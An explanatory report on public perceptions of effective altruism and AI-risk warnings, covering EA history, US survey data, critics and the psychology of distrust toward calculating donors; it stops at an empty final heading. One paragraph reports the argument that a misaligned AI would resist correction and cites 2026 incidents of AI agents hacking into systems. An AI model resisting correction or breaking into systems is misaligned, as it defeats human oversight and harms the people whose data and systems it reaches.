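# How outsiders have received effective altruism and warnings about AI, and what it costs to voice them

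## Effective altruism, AI risk and the people who judge them

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways to do the most good. It began in Oxford in 2009 with a pledge to give to charity. Some members later came to think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and EA donors helped fund the field that tries to prevent one. Outsiders now tend to encounter the charity movement and the AI warnings together, often in the same headline, and many judge them as one. But the arguments for each are separate, and plenty of people accept one without the other.

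### A pledge in Oxford

The movement's best-known thought experiment comes from a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. Anyone who walked past a child drowning in a shallow pond would jump in, even if it ruined their shoes. Singer argues that people in rich countries routinely fail to save distant children, though modest sums would buy bednets or supplements that keep them alive. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, recalls that the thought experiment helped inspire the Oxford students who started EA.

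If the pond creates a duty to give, the choice of charity matters, since one charity may save many more lives than another with the same money. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can in 2009 with Bernadette Young, Ord's wife and then a physician in training. Members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they think most effective. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem and working out which causes saved the most lives per dollar. The society had 23 members at its launch and 11,539 in 2026. Some effective altruists go further and "earn to give", taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary.

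To choose among causes, members ask whether a problem is "important, neglected, and tractable". Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, restates these criteria as plain questions: how many people a project would reach, whether others already have the problem in hand, whether the work would go ahead without EA money, and whether it holds up when tested. On this basis, money has gone to bednets, seasonal malaria medicine and vitamin A. It has also gone to bans on pesticides used for suicide in poor farming countries, getting lead out of paint and turmeric, testing sewage for new diseases, and the American campaign for building more homes. Farm animals are another long-standing cause. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, is the main channel for the health money. Singer puts the total at $1.4 billion, given to charities that GiveWell estimates will save over 340,000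 lives.

### How part of the movement came to put AI first

The same habit of calculation led some members from bednets to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. They reasoned that if a child's distance in miles makes no moral difference, distance in time should make none either. Longtermists hold that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some choices made now could decide whether they live at all. To them, the largest problem therefore looks like existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

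To illustrate with invented round numbers, suppose a trillion people will live if humanity gets through this century, and a project cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. The project then saves a million lives in expectation (a trillion multiplied by one millionth), about three times as many as GiveWell expects its $1.4 billion to save. The result depends entirely on the trillion and the one in a million, and nobody can measure either. People can also worry about AI without accepting longtermism. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could come within a few decades has reason enough in the lives of people already born.

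The argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic begins with companies trying to build systems that outdo people at most mental work. *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, a radio piece by Kaste, explains that whoever builds something smarter than people has to keep it on their side, a problem researchers call alignment. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their goals line by line, so a system that behaves well in tests may not do so in situations the tests left out. A system with a goal even slightly different from the one its makers intended would usually pursue that goal better if nobody could switch it off, which gives it a reason to resist correction. If it is also more capable than the people trying to correct it, they may fail, and they may not get a second try. This harm is speculative, because it has not yet happened at the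 scale feared and people argue for it from reasoning or early signs. Singer's examples of early signs include the 2026 hacks in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database.

Many who accept this argument have no tie to EA. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest prize for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger full-time and put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Bengio began campaigning the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, is not worried. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a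 similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander is arguing that the worry does not come from people on company payrolls, but the survey also bears on EA, because researchers qualified for it through their conference papers and not through any movement.

AI rose gradually as a priority within EA and did not push out the older causes. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, traces members' priorities through the movement's own surveys from 2015 to 2024. Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. AI risks and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have climbed steadily since the surveys first included them. By 2024, around 70% of some 1,850 respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% rated global health and poverty just as high. Respondents tended to rank AI higher if they endorsed longtermism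 or were willing to back unlikely bets with a large payoff, and lower if they deferred more to mainstream experts. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the geneticist Nadav Brandes recalls that he first found the turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but later decided this reaction was "totally wrong".

Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it. He told the news agency AFP, in an article eNCA carried, that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that global health has received much more money for many years. Olvera sees AI safety and effective altruism drifting apart, since AI safety now has its own training programmes and many people who enter the field through them care about AI but have no interest in effective altruism.

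### Who the members are

Critics emphasize the demographics of effective altruists, using figures from the movement's own surveys. Of the 2,078 respondents to the 2024 survey, 68.8% were men and 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. About 70% placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right, and most of the rest chose the centre or libertarian. About a quarter were vegan. The 2024 survey had no question about religion, but about 80% of the 3,567 respondents to the previous one, *EA Survey 2022*, were atheist, agnostic or non-religious.

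The researchers who collect these numbers caution that the movement's true make-up is unknown, so nobody can check how well the sample matches it. They suspect that loosely attached members are less likely to reply. The number of respondents also fell by roughly 40% between the two surveys, which makes small changes from one to the next hard to interpret.

Nolan and Forlini remark that the profile makes EA easy to caricature as elitist and out of touch. The profile is relevant to a fairer complaint, that a narrow group is setting priorities for everyone else, but not to whether AI is dangerous. According to Ballan's summary, commitment to the movement predicts a member's priorities far better than sex or race does. Asked to divide EA's resources, the whole sample gave slightly more to near-term help for people (36.6%) than to longtermist causes (35.0%), while highly engaged members gave 29.6%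 to near-term help and 38.9% to longtermist causes. Outsiders are presumably more likely to meet highly engaged members, and so may think the movement is more absorbed in the far future than its ordinary members are.

### Four things an outsider may be judging

Someone who distrusts "effective altruism" may be objecting to the name, the ideas, the people and institutions, or the claim about AI risk. People often accept one of these and reject another.

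People can worry about AI without calling themselves effective altruists. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was debating how to handle superintelligent AI with safety researchers in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, as Alexander documents. Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism. Yet neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Declining the label is weak evidence about a person's beliefs, since a label can become a liability for reasons unrelated to the ideas.

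Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, objects to the ideas themselves. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he accepts that AI could soon be capable of causing human extinction, and he thinks one way this might happen is through total utilitarianism, a moral theory he associates with EA. It holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings. If AI systems could feel, and could turn electricity into pleasure more efficiently than people can, the theory would favour giving them the resources even if people went without. Hendrycks wants concern for others to depend on how closely connected they are to oneself. He concedes that perhaps none of the EA-linked staff he names would endorse extinction. EA and utilitarianism also overlap but are not the same, and a member can value evidence and impartiality without wanting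 to maximise that sum.

Two articles, for example, criticise the people and institutions involved while accepting some of their ideas. The development economist Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, fully supports measuring what each charitable dollar achieves, but complains that economists were doing it first. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes years before EA existed and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2019. In Scharpf's view, wealthy technologists then took over the idea and used it to excuse reckless profit. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, does not dispute the alarm about AI, but thinks effective altruists have grown too close to the AI companies to act on it and wants "humanists" to take the lead.

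People can also support effective altruism without accepting the claim about AI. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett still identifies as an effective altruist, citing the principles of using evidence and reason, ranking problems by their scale, and giving due consideration to foreigners and animals. But Barnett disagrees with most of the community about slowing AI down, and thinks the case for doing so depends on questionable factual assumptions. Singer defends the movement against its attackers and supports its work on AI, but adds, "I am not an AI doomer," using a usually hostile term for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe. Olvera guesses that people who put the odds of extinction above 50% are a loud minority even within AI safety.

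### Who is doing the judging

The people who judge effective altruism (EA) and AI risk differ at least as much as the two subjects do. The general public is the largest audience, and in September 2026 Scribner's headline still called EA an "obscure philosophy". Academic critics have known it for longer. Crary's *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) treats EA as a programme for rationalising charitable giving and opposes it from within moral philosophy.

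AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. AlgorithmWatch, a group that examines automated decision-making, argues in a position paper that imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers draw attention away from immediate effects that are harder to quantify. Some of the harshest critics of effective altruism (EA) have had close ties to it. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls EA "a dangerous cult" and dates a change of mind about it to 2019, soon after a colleague at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk had called the movement "the devil".

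The AI industry has a stake in how warnings about AI are judged, and its leaders disagree about them. Politicians and political writers on the right and left criticize effective altruism for different reasons. On the right, Atwell (2026), in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*, objects to its morality. On the left, Jacob Davis complains in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that its money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. The AI debate has more than two sides. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices, and *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) had already sorted people by whether they were motivated by far-future fears, current problems, revenue or national security.

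These audiences arrived at different times. Giving What We Can was founded in 2009 and the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012, and in 2015 MacAskill and Singer each published a book introducing the movement to general readers. In 2017 the EA-linked funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been the face of EA, collapsed in 2022. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, and Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the heads of the biggest AI companies had not signed. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were issuing warnings of their own, and Trump administration officials were attacking EA by name. *The Economist* put EA on its cover in October, and Anthropic's shares began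 trading on 19 November. *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) cites a *TechCrunch* estimate that the flotation could direct up to $156 billion to philanthropy.

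## What the public knows and thinks

Polls on this subject measure awareness, approval and concern. Awareness is whether someone has heard of EA. Approval is whether they like it, judging either from what they already know or from a description in the questionnaire. Concern is how much they worry about AI, or how dangerous they think it is. In the United States in 2024 and 2025, hardly anyone had heard of EA, most people liked it once they read a description, and many worried about AI without having heard of EA.

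The fullest figures come from Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a repeated survey of US adults. The first wave ran from July to September 2024 with 4,890 respondents, and the second from February to April 2025 with about 5,600. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, adjusted the results to match the adult population on age, sex, income, education, race, region and party. It has a stake in the answers, and one of its researchers, discussing the first wave, wrote about what they meant for "our outreach". Still, its method produces much lower awareness figures than a simple question would, which a promoter would be unlikely to want.

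### Few Americans have heard of EA

People often tell pollsters they know things they don't. *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, an earlier survey, dealt with this by listing the term with 19 unrelated items, so respondents could not guess what the survey was about. Rethink Priorities thinks that people who over-claim don't want to look ignorant and tick terms that sound familiar, but that few are lying outright.

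Pulse also begins with a list of terms, one of which, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", is invented. Respondents who tick "Effective Altruism" then say whether they have at least a basic understanding of it, and those who say yes must explain it in their own words. Researchers judge the explanations by two standards. To meet the stringent one, an answer must refer unmistakably to a core idea, such as doing the most good possible through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with the movement. The permissive standard also accepts vaguer answers that seem to be on the right track. Definitions copied from the internet do not count.

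In the second wave, 12% of adults claimed to have heard of EA and 8% claimed to have heard of Globally Neutral Advocacy. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 1–2% had really heard of EA by the permissive standard, and about 1% or slightly less by the stringent one. The first wave gave almost the same results. Comparing these results with Rethink Priorities' older surveys, *Pulse 2024* found no reliable rise in awareness since FTX collapsed.

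The movement's organisations and leading figures are little better known. In the second wave, 6% claimed to have heard of GiveWell and 4% of Open Philanthropy, compared with 59% for the Gates Foundation and 63% for Doctors Without Borders. Between 1% and 2% claimed to have heard of William MacAskill. In the first wave, about as many people claimed to have heard of MacAskill as of Jim Spacer, a fictitious person. Far more people had heard of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried (20%), than could explain effective altruism, which he promoted.

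Men were two to three times as likely as women to know of EA, and it was best known among people aged 25 to 45, the highly educated and the well paid. Graduates of elite universities were more likely to know of it than other graduates. Rethink Priorities' work on elite American campuses suggests that awareness there could average over 10%. Journalists, congressional staff and technology workers are probably more like elite graduates than like the average adult, so EA can have a reputation in Washington or San Francisco but almost none nationally.

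### Most people like the description

At the end of the survey, respondents who had not heard of EA read a short description of it. It described EA as a philosophy and community whose members use evidence to work out how to do the most good, for example by comparing charities' impact per dollar, and then act on what they find. It listed EA's main causes as global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future, such as AI. Respondents then rated how positive or negative they felt about EA.

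| Reaction to the description, among people who had not heard of EA | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, all adults | 64% | 57% |
| Negative, all adults | 9% | 7% |
| Positive, Democrats | 73% | 67% |
| Positive, Republicans | 59% | 50% |

Nearly everyone in the survey belongs to this group, so these percentages are fairly precise. Rethink Priorities calls the decline between the waves small but detectable. People mostly moved from positive to neutral, and the negative share did not grow. The decline was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Republicans were already the least favourable group, and by the second wave 10% of them reacted negatively, compared with 4% of Democrats.

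The 57% figure does not show support for what effective altruists ask of people, because the description makes no demands and few people would object to using evidence to do good. The response was much cooler when the first wave did describe a demand. Half the respondents read the argument that average Americans are rich by world standards, so most of them could and should give 10% of their income to charities helping people in poor countries. More disagreed than agreed, and over three times as many strongly disagreed as strongly agreed. The wording was blunter than that of the real pledges, which may have reduced support.

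Part of the resistance may come from people not knowing how rich they are. The other half of the sample estimated what share of the world's households they were better off than. Those with a household income of $50,000 to $79,999 before tax guessed 43% on average. According to a Giving What We Can calculator, a family of four with $50,000 after tax is better off than roughly 83%. Rethink Priorities doubts that correcting the mistake would change many minds, because people compare themselves with their neighbours and have bills to pay.

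People's preferences among causes also differ from EA's. Respondents rated cancer research and mental health highest when asked what the world should tackle. Global health came in the middle, and pandemic preparedness, existential risk, AI risk and farmed animal welfare were in the bottom half. Still, the average rating for nearly every cause was much closer to "extremely important" than to "not at all important". Rethink Priorities estimates that 69% of adults would support donations to cancer research more than donations to global health. Few people compare charities. About 54% of adults said they had given to charity in the past year, but only 2% of donors had used a recognised charity evaluator, and only two people in the whole sample named one that focuses on effective giving.

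### The few who already knew of EA

In the second wave, 65–70% of people who had genuinely heard of EA were positive about it and 20–28% were negative. These figures, often cited as the movement's approval rating, describe only about 56 people, or 1% of 5,600 respondents. In a simple random sample of that size, a 65% share has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so true approval could plausibly be anywhere from the low fifties to the high seventies. Weighting usually makes the margin somewhat wider.

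In the comments under *Pulse 2024*, the researchers report that 39 people in the first wave met the stringent standard and another 34 met only the permissive one. Among the 39, 51% approved of EA and 38% viewed it negatively. Among all 73, 70% approved and 22% viewed it negatively. The margin of error on the 51% is about 16 points, so the apparent rise to at least 65% by the second wave is not evidence that EA became more popular. Rethink Priorities tested for a change in ratings between the waves and found none it could distinguish from chance.

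One reader of *Pulse 2024* asked whether the 51% and the 70% meant that people like EA less the more they know about it. The researchers replied that the two standards measure how sure a coder can be that someone has come across EA, not how much they know about it, and that a person with badly mistaken ideas about EA can still meet the stringent one. Mentioning FTX was enough to meet it, and all nine people who did so disliked EA. Roughly 15 of the 39 were negative. Without those nine, about 6 of the remaining 30 would be, or one in five, close to the figure for the larger group. So the lower approval among the 39 may be due in large part to how the researchers sorted the answers.

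The second wave instead compared people who had heard of FTX with people who had not. Among those who met the stringent standard for knowing EA, people who had heard of FTX rated EA 4.4, and people who had not rated it 5.6. With the permissive standard, the ratings were 4.5 and 5.5. Both gaps are larger than chance would easily produce, even in groups this small. Among those who met the permissive standard, most people with a negative view of EA had heard of FTX.

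It is harder to tell whether FTX caused the dislike. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may have learned of EA only through the scandal and never had a good opinion of it, while others may have already disliked the movement and seen FTX as a convenient example. It also warns against concluding that people who now like EA would turn against it if they heard about FTX. The share of the public who had heard of FTX fell by three points between the waves, to 16%.

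Scribner reported that senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking EA in September 2026, more than a year after both waves had ended. The following month, Singer defended the movement, writing that most people familiar with its tenets support it. He linked to *The Economist*'s October article on EA but gave no percentage. His claim would fit the Pulse results, but like them it would describe only people who know the movement, and the attacks may have changed who those people are. Someone who first heard of EA from a hostile official could easily resemble the nine who knew it through FTX.

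### "Longtermism" is the least popular name

Since so few people know the movement, they mostly judge its terms by their wording. Rethink Priorities ran several studies that presented EA and related ideas to the public under different names and descriptions. "Longtermism" did badly in all of them, though younger people minded it less. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did well whether people saw the name, a description or both. "Effective giving" was popular as a name, but less so when a description came with it.

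One of the studies compared broad ideas with specific causes. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction were roughly level at the top. Climate change, effective altruism and effective giving formed a second group, and longtermism came last. The researchers warn against strong conclusions because the results may depend on the wording they chose, and they would like larger samples.

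The public is unlikely to have considered longtermism and rejected it. In Pulse, only 5% claimed to have heard of the term, fewer than claimed to know an invented term. The word may sound like jargon, or suggest putting the future ahead of the present, whereas "catastrophic risk reduction" describes making something bad less likely. Much of the work could be described either way. A campaigner who talks about preventing catastrophes therefore starts with an advantage over one who talks about the long-run future, even if both want money for the same project.

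### Concern about AI does not depend on EA

Only 1–2% of Americans are aware of EA, so very few of those who worry about AI can have knowingly got that worry from EA. The movement may still have influenced them indirectly, through researchers it funded or news stories that never mentioned it. Pulse cannot trace that influence, but it shows how worried people were. Rethink Priorities asked the same question in April 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular, and again in the first wave of Pulse.

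| How much US adults worried about AI's effect on their lives and society | April 2023 | July–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 19% |
| Only a little | 44% | 41% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 27% |
| A lot | 7% | 11% |
| Nearly all the time | under 1% | 3% |

The share who worried at least a fair amount rose from under 30% to about 41%. Rethink Priorities estimates that a person picked at random from the 2024 survey has about a 58% chance of being more worried than one picked from the earlier survey, where 50% would mean no change. The increase over about 16 months was modest, and in 2024 most people still worried little or not at all.

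In the first wave, people also said how far they agreed with three positions on AI. The first was that advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity and so needs research, regulation or even a pause. The second was that ethical problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy deserve more attention than speculative harms. The third was that companies should develop AI as fast as possible to gain the benefits. On average, people agreed with the first two, more strongly with the first, and disagreed with the third. Women were warier than men on all three.

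People who agreed with one of the first two positions tended to agree with the other, even though the two seem like rivals (the correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A tendency to agree with any survey statement can't fully explain this, because respondents with that tendency would also have agreed with the third position. Rethink Priorities interprets agreement with the first two as reflecting a general sense that AI could do harm.

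More recent polls suggest that unease is widespread. Singer cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than two thirds of Americans expressed concern about how fast AI is developing. *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (International Business Times, 2026) covers a poll in which more than six in ten respondents saw a high or very high risk that AI will make many jobs useless. The three polls asked about different things, so these numbers and the 41% from 2024 are not evidence of a surge.

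### Asking about extinction

The choice of question matters even more when the subject is human extinction. In the first wave of Pulse, the same population agreed that AI could become a significant danger to humanity, mostly reported little worry about AI, and placed AI risk in the bottom half of a list of causes. These answers are compatible, because someone can think a danger is real, seldom think about it, and still care more about cancer. But a campaigner could quote the first result as proof of alarm, and an opponent could quote the other two as proof of indifference.

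The statement about danger to humanity is also easy to agree with. It says only that AI *could* become a significant danger, which people can accept even if they think the chance is small, and a "significant danger" need not kill everyone. It then lists research, regulation and a pause together, so both people who only want more research and people who want to stop development can agree. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to how many people expect extinction or would support a pause.

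Asking for a probability would be more exact, but it has its own problems. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, between about 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, depending on how the question was worded. That share would include people who expect humanity to survive under the control of machines. Most members of the public have also never had to estimate the chance of the world ending, and some of their answers will be guesses made on the spot. To find out how much the wording affects the public's answers, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and give each half a different version of the question.

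Party made much less difference to views of AI risk than to views of EA. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans gave AI risk similar ratings as a cause, while Democrats rated climate change 8.7 on average and Republicans rated it 5.8. In the same survey, the share of people who liked the description of EA differed by 14 points between the parties, and the gap widened to 17 points in 2025. Persuading voters that worrying about AI is an effective altruist idea may therefore make that worry more partisan.

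## Why people who calculate how to do good are distrusted

Most Americans like EA when they read a description of it, but people respond less warmly when psychologists describe a person who puts strangers before relatives. In several experiments, people judged such a person to be just as moral as someone who put a relative first, but less loyal and a worse choice of friend.

### Judging an act and judging a person

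A moral character judgement is about whether a person is honest, warm and loyal, and whether others can rely on them. It is separate from judging whether the person's act was right and how much good it did. People use acts as evidence of character, so the two judgements usually agree, but they differ when a good act suggests something unwelcome about the person who did it. Suppose a man misses his daughter's wedding to work in a flood shelter. He may have done more good that day than any of the guests, but his daughter might reasonably conclude that she can't count on him.

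Much of the research concerns consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its results. In *Impartial Beneficence*, Everett separates two attitudes associated with it. Instrumental harm means accepting the sacrifice of one person to save a greater number, and impartial beneficence means equal concern for everyone's welfare. Everett criticizes psychologists for relying on dilemmas about sacrifice and ignoring impartial beneficence. EA mostly involves impartial beneficence, since buying bednets, for example, doesn't require harming anyone.

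### The grandmother and the mosquito nets

In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) studied both attitudes in four online experiments with 2,086 participants. In the first, 192 people read about a woman who could help either one relative or a larger number of strangers. In one version, a grandmother can spend $2,000 she has won on fixing her grandson's car or on mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. In the other, an engineer can spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses after a flood. Some participants learned that the woman had helped her relative, and the rest that she had helped the strangers.

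| Average rating out of 7 | Helped the relative | Helped the strangers | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 | 0.02 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 | 0.37 |
| Warm | 6.27 | 5.28 | 0.81 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 | 1.61 |
| Would make a good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 | 0.87 |
| Would make a good boss | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0.00 |
| Would make a good president | 4.53 | 5.13 | 0.42 |

The effect size d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Participants thought the woman equally moral whichever choice she made. If she chose the strangers, they thought her far less loyal but better suited to being president.

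In the other three experiments, participants rated someone who had only given an opinion on such a dilemma. Each time, they again rated the person who favoured the strangers as less loyal (d between 1.15 and 1.33), and as a worse friend and spouse. The gap in warmth was smaller than before in all three experiments, and chance could explain it. A small gap in morality appeared only in the last experiment, with 456 people. Participants in that experiment rated the motives of the person who favoured the strangers as more altruistic (5.18 versus 4.08 out of 7).

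Participants treated the two kinds of partner almost identically when real money was at stake. In the second experiment, 953 people could send a partner up to 30 cents, knowing that the sum would double and that the partner could keep all of it. On average they sent 18.5 cents to partners who had put the relative first and 18.6 cents to those who had put the strangers first. In the third experiment, 485 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by cheating but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do. About seven in ten cooperated with either partner, though 62% said they would rather have played with someone who put the relative first. "Distrust" may therefore be too strong a word for how people feel about impartial givers, at least when dealing with a stranger over small sums.

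People judged instrumental harm much more severely. In the second experiment, some partners endorsed pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, or sacrificing lab assistants to identify a vaccine. Participants rated them far less moral than partners who opposed such harm (d = 1.04) and gave them less money (17.2 cents versus 20.1). A movement for impartial giving could therefore lose a lot of trust if outsiders come to believe that its members would also hurt people for the greater good.

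### Whom the donor owes

Observers seem to object to helping distant people when someone closer goes without as a result. *Biased Benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2019) found that people generally look favourably on helping both close and distant recipients, but think it less acceptable to give distant people resources that could have gone to someone closer, even when the distant people would gain more. In the 2022 version, which has four studies, observers also thought worse of such helpers' relationships.

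McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) trace these judgements to obligation. Observers thought less of people who failed to help someone they seemed obliged to help. But when a person's role required impartiality, observers judged that person more moral and trustworthy for helping a stranger than for helping a relative. For example, a mayor who gives a housing grant to his nephew ahead of a needier stranger is corrupt, even if he is being loyal to his family. This could explain why favouring strangers did no harm to a would-be boss in Everett and colleagues' first experiment and helped a would-be president.

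People apply a similar standard to feelings. *Against Empathy Bias* (604 participants) found that people preferred someone who feels more for those close to them over someone who feels more for distant people, but rated equal empathy for everyone as the most moral. So observers may accept a donor who treats strangers and family equally and object only when strangers seem to come first, though a relative who needed the money may not see the difference.

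The evidence on morality is less consistent than that on loyalty. *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping* (2025) cites several studies in which people who helped strangers instead of family seemed less moral, but Everett and colleagues found this in only one of four experiments, and the effect was weak. Different stakes may explain some of the disagreement, since few people would think a grandmother has much of a duty to pay for car repairs.

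### Dislike of the calculation itself

Donors can also calculate without neglecting anyone close to them, for instance when they compare two charities that both work abroad. *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) reports seven studies comparing "deliberators", who weigh charities' cost-effectiveness, with "empathizers", who respond to the feelings of the people in need. Observers thought deliberators were less moral and less desirable as social partners. People predicted this penalty accurately, and when the researchers drew attention to reputation, people became more likely to choose causes that evoked more empathy but did less good per dollar.

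Observers may be treating emotion as a sign of reliability. Someone who is moved by suffering will probably help whenever they come across it, including when the observer is the one suffering, whereas someone who compares costs might find a better use for the money. In PsyPost's *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability*, the researcher Turpin similarly suggests that people who make calculated sacrifices seem unpredictable because some hypothetical offer could always lead them to break a deal. Turpin studied only decisions to kill for a greater good, so applying this explanation to charity is a guess.

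Effective altruists probably don't lack feeling, though observers who see their calculations but not their empathy may infer that they do. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* compares effective altruists, people who have made extraordinary sacrifices such as donating an organ, and ordinary adults. The altruists showed more empathy than the ordinary adults, and effective altruists with greater empathic ability donated more to effective charities.

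*How Donor Motives Shape Third-Party Perceptions* (2026) reports that observers' judgements of donors depended on whether the donors explained their own motives. In its seven studies, 1,690 people judged hypothetical donors who gave identical amounts out of either justice or generosity. When donors described their own motives, those who cited generosity seemed less moral, warm and competent than those who cited justice, and more interested in improving their reputation. Effective altruists often pledge in public and explain their reasons at length, which may attract suspicion that quieter donors avoid.

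### Do-gooder derogation

Some hostility towards do-gooders has little to do with how they decide what good to do. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) study what meat-eaters think of vegetarians. They argue that people disparage those who act on principle because they expect such people to judge them as morally lacking. This bears directly on EA, because many of its members are vegan.

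In one study, 47 meat-eating students wrote down three words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% of them gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The students rated vegetarians slightly more moral than meat-eaters, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, but they expected vegetarians to rate themselves 2.89 points above meat-eaters. The larger the gap a student expected, the more negative their words tended to be (a correlation of −0.52).

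Minson and Monin tested whether feeling judged causes the hostility by having 255 meat-eating students rate vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. One randomly chosen group first answered four questions about morality, including how vegetarians would judge them. This lowered their ratings of vegetarians by 0.17 points out of 7, an effect size of about 0.3. The effect is small, but answering four questions is a mild provocation, and the students learned nothing new about vegetarians from it.

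Vegetarians did judge meat-eaters negatively, but less harshly than meat-eaters expected. In a follow-up with 67 people, vegetarians rated meat-eaters' morality at −0.33 on a scale from −3 to 3, while meat-eaters expected −1.14. Hostility toward vegetarians was also not universal. Guidetti, Graziani and Cavazza (2022) point out that 53% of the students in the first study gave only neutral or positive words for vegetarians, and Minson and Monin themselves describe the attitude as ambivalence.

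An unplanned result hints that insulting do-gooders can even help their cause. Students who rated vegetarians after thinking about how vegetarians would judge them later defended meat-eating slightly less than students who had rated them beforehand. Minson and Monin speculate that insulting vegetarians eased the threat of being judged, so students had less need to attack their ideas. The difference was borderline, but it is still a reason not to assume that everyone who mocks effective altruists rejects what they say about charity.

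Do-gooder derogation and dislike of calculation come from different worries. People who dislike calculation worry about how the donor would treat a friend, so their reaction should depend heavily on how the donor chooses and very little on their own generosity. In do-gooder derogation, people feel reproached and worry about their own standing, so they should resent a warm, impulsive donor as much as a calculating one, and mind less if they already give as much themselves.

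### One donor and four explanations

Suppose Maria has $20,000 to give, and a child in her town needs a $20,000 operation. Maria buys bednets instead. At the average cost implied by the GiveWell figures that Singer cites, $20,000 would save nearly five lives. When she tells her neighbours that she compared the cost per life, they may think less of her for any of the reasons above.

| Explanation | What the neighbours hold against Maria | What should remove the objection |
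|---|---|---|
| Broken obligation | She let down a child she had a duty to help | She is spending a public fund that she must share out impartially |
| Dislike of calculation | Comparing costs seems cold, and she might do the same to them | She gives to the same charity because a photograph moved her |
| Unpredictability | They can't tell when she would drop them for a better use of her time or money | She keeps to a fixed rule that everyone knows |
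| Do-gooder derogation | Her gift makes them feel judged for giving less | They give as much as she does |

All four explanations predict that Maria will lose some friends, so her unpopularity alone would not show which is correct. To find out, a researcher would have to change the details in the last column one at a time. Obligation should matter less here than it did with Susan, because a neighbour's child has a weaker claim to help than a grandson does, although an operation is more important than a car.

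Maria is also at a disadvantage because nobody can name the children she saved. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* describes the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to help more when a single identified person is in need, but cautions that it is not among the most robust findings. The same paper cites research in which people who gave their time seemed more praiseworthy than people who gave money. That wouldn't distinguish between Maria's options, since she would have given money for the operation too.

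### From invented donors to a real movement

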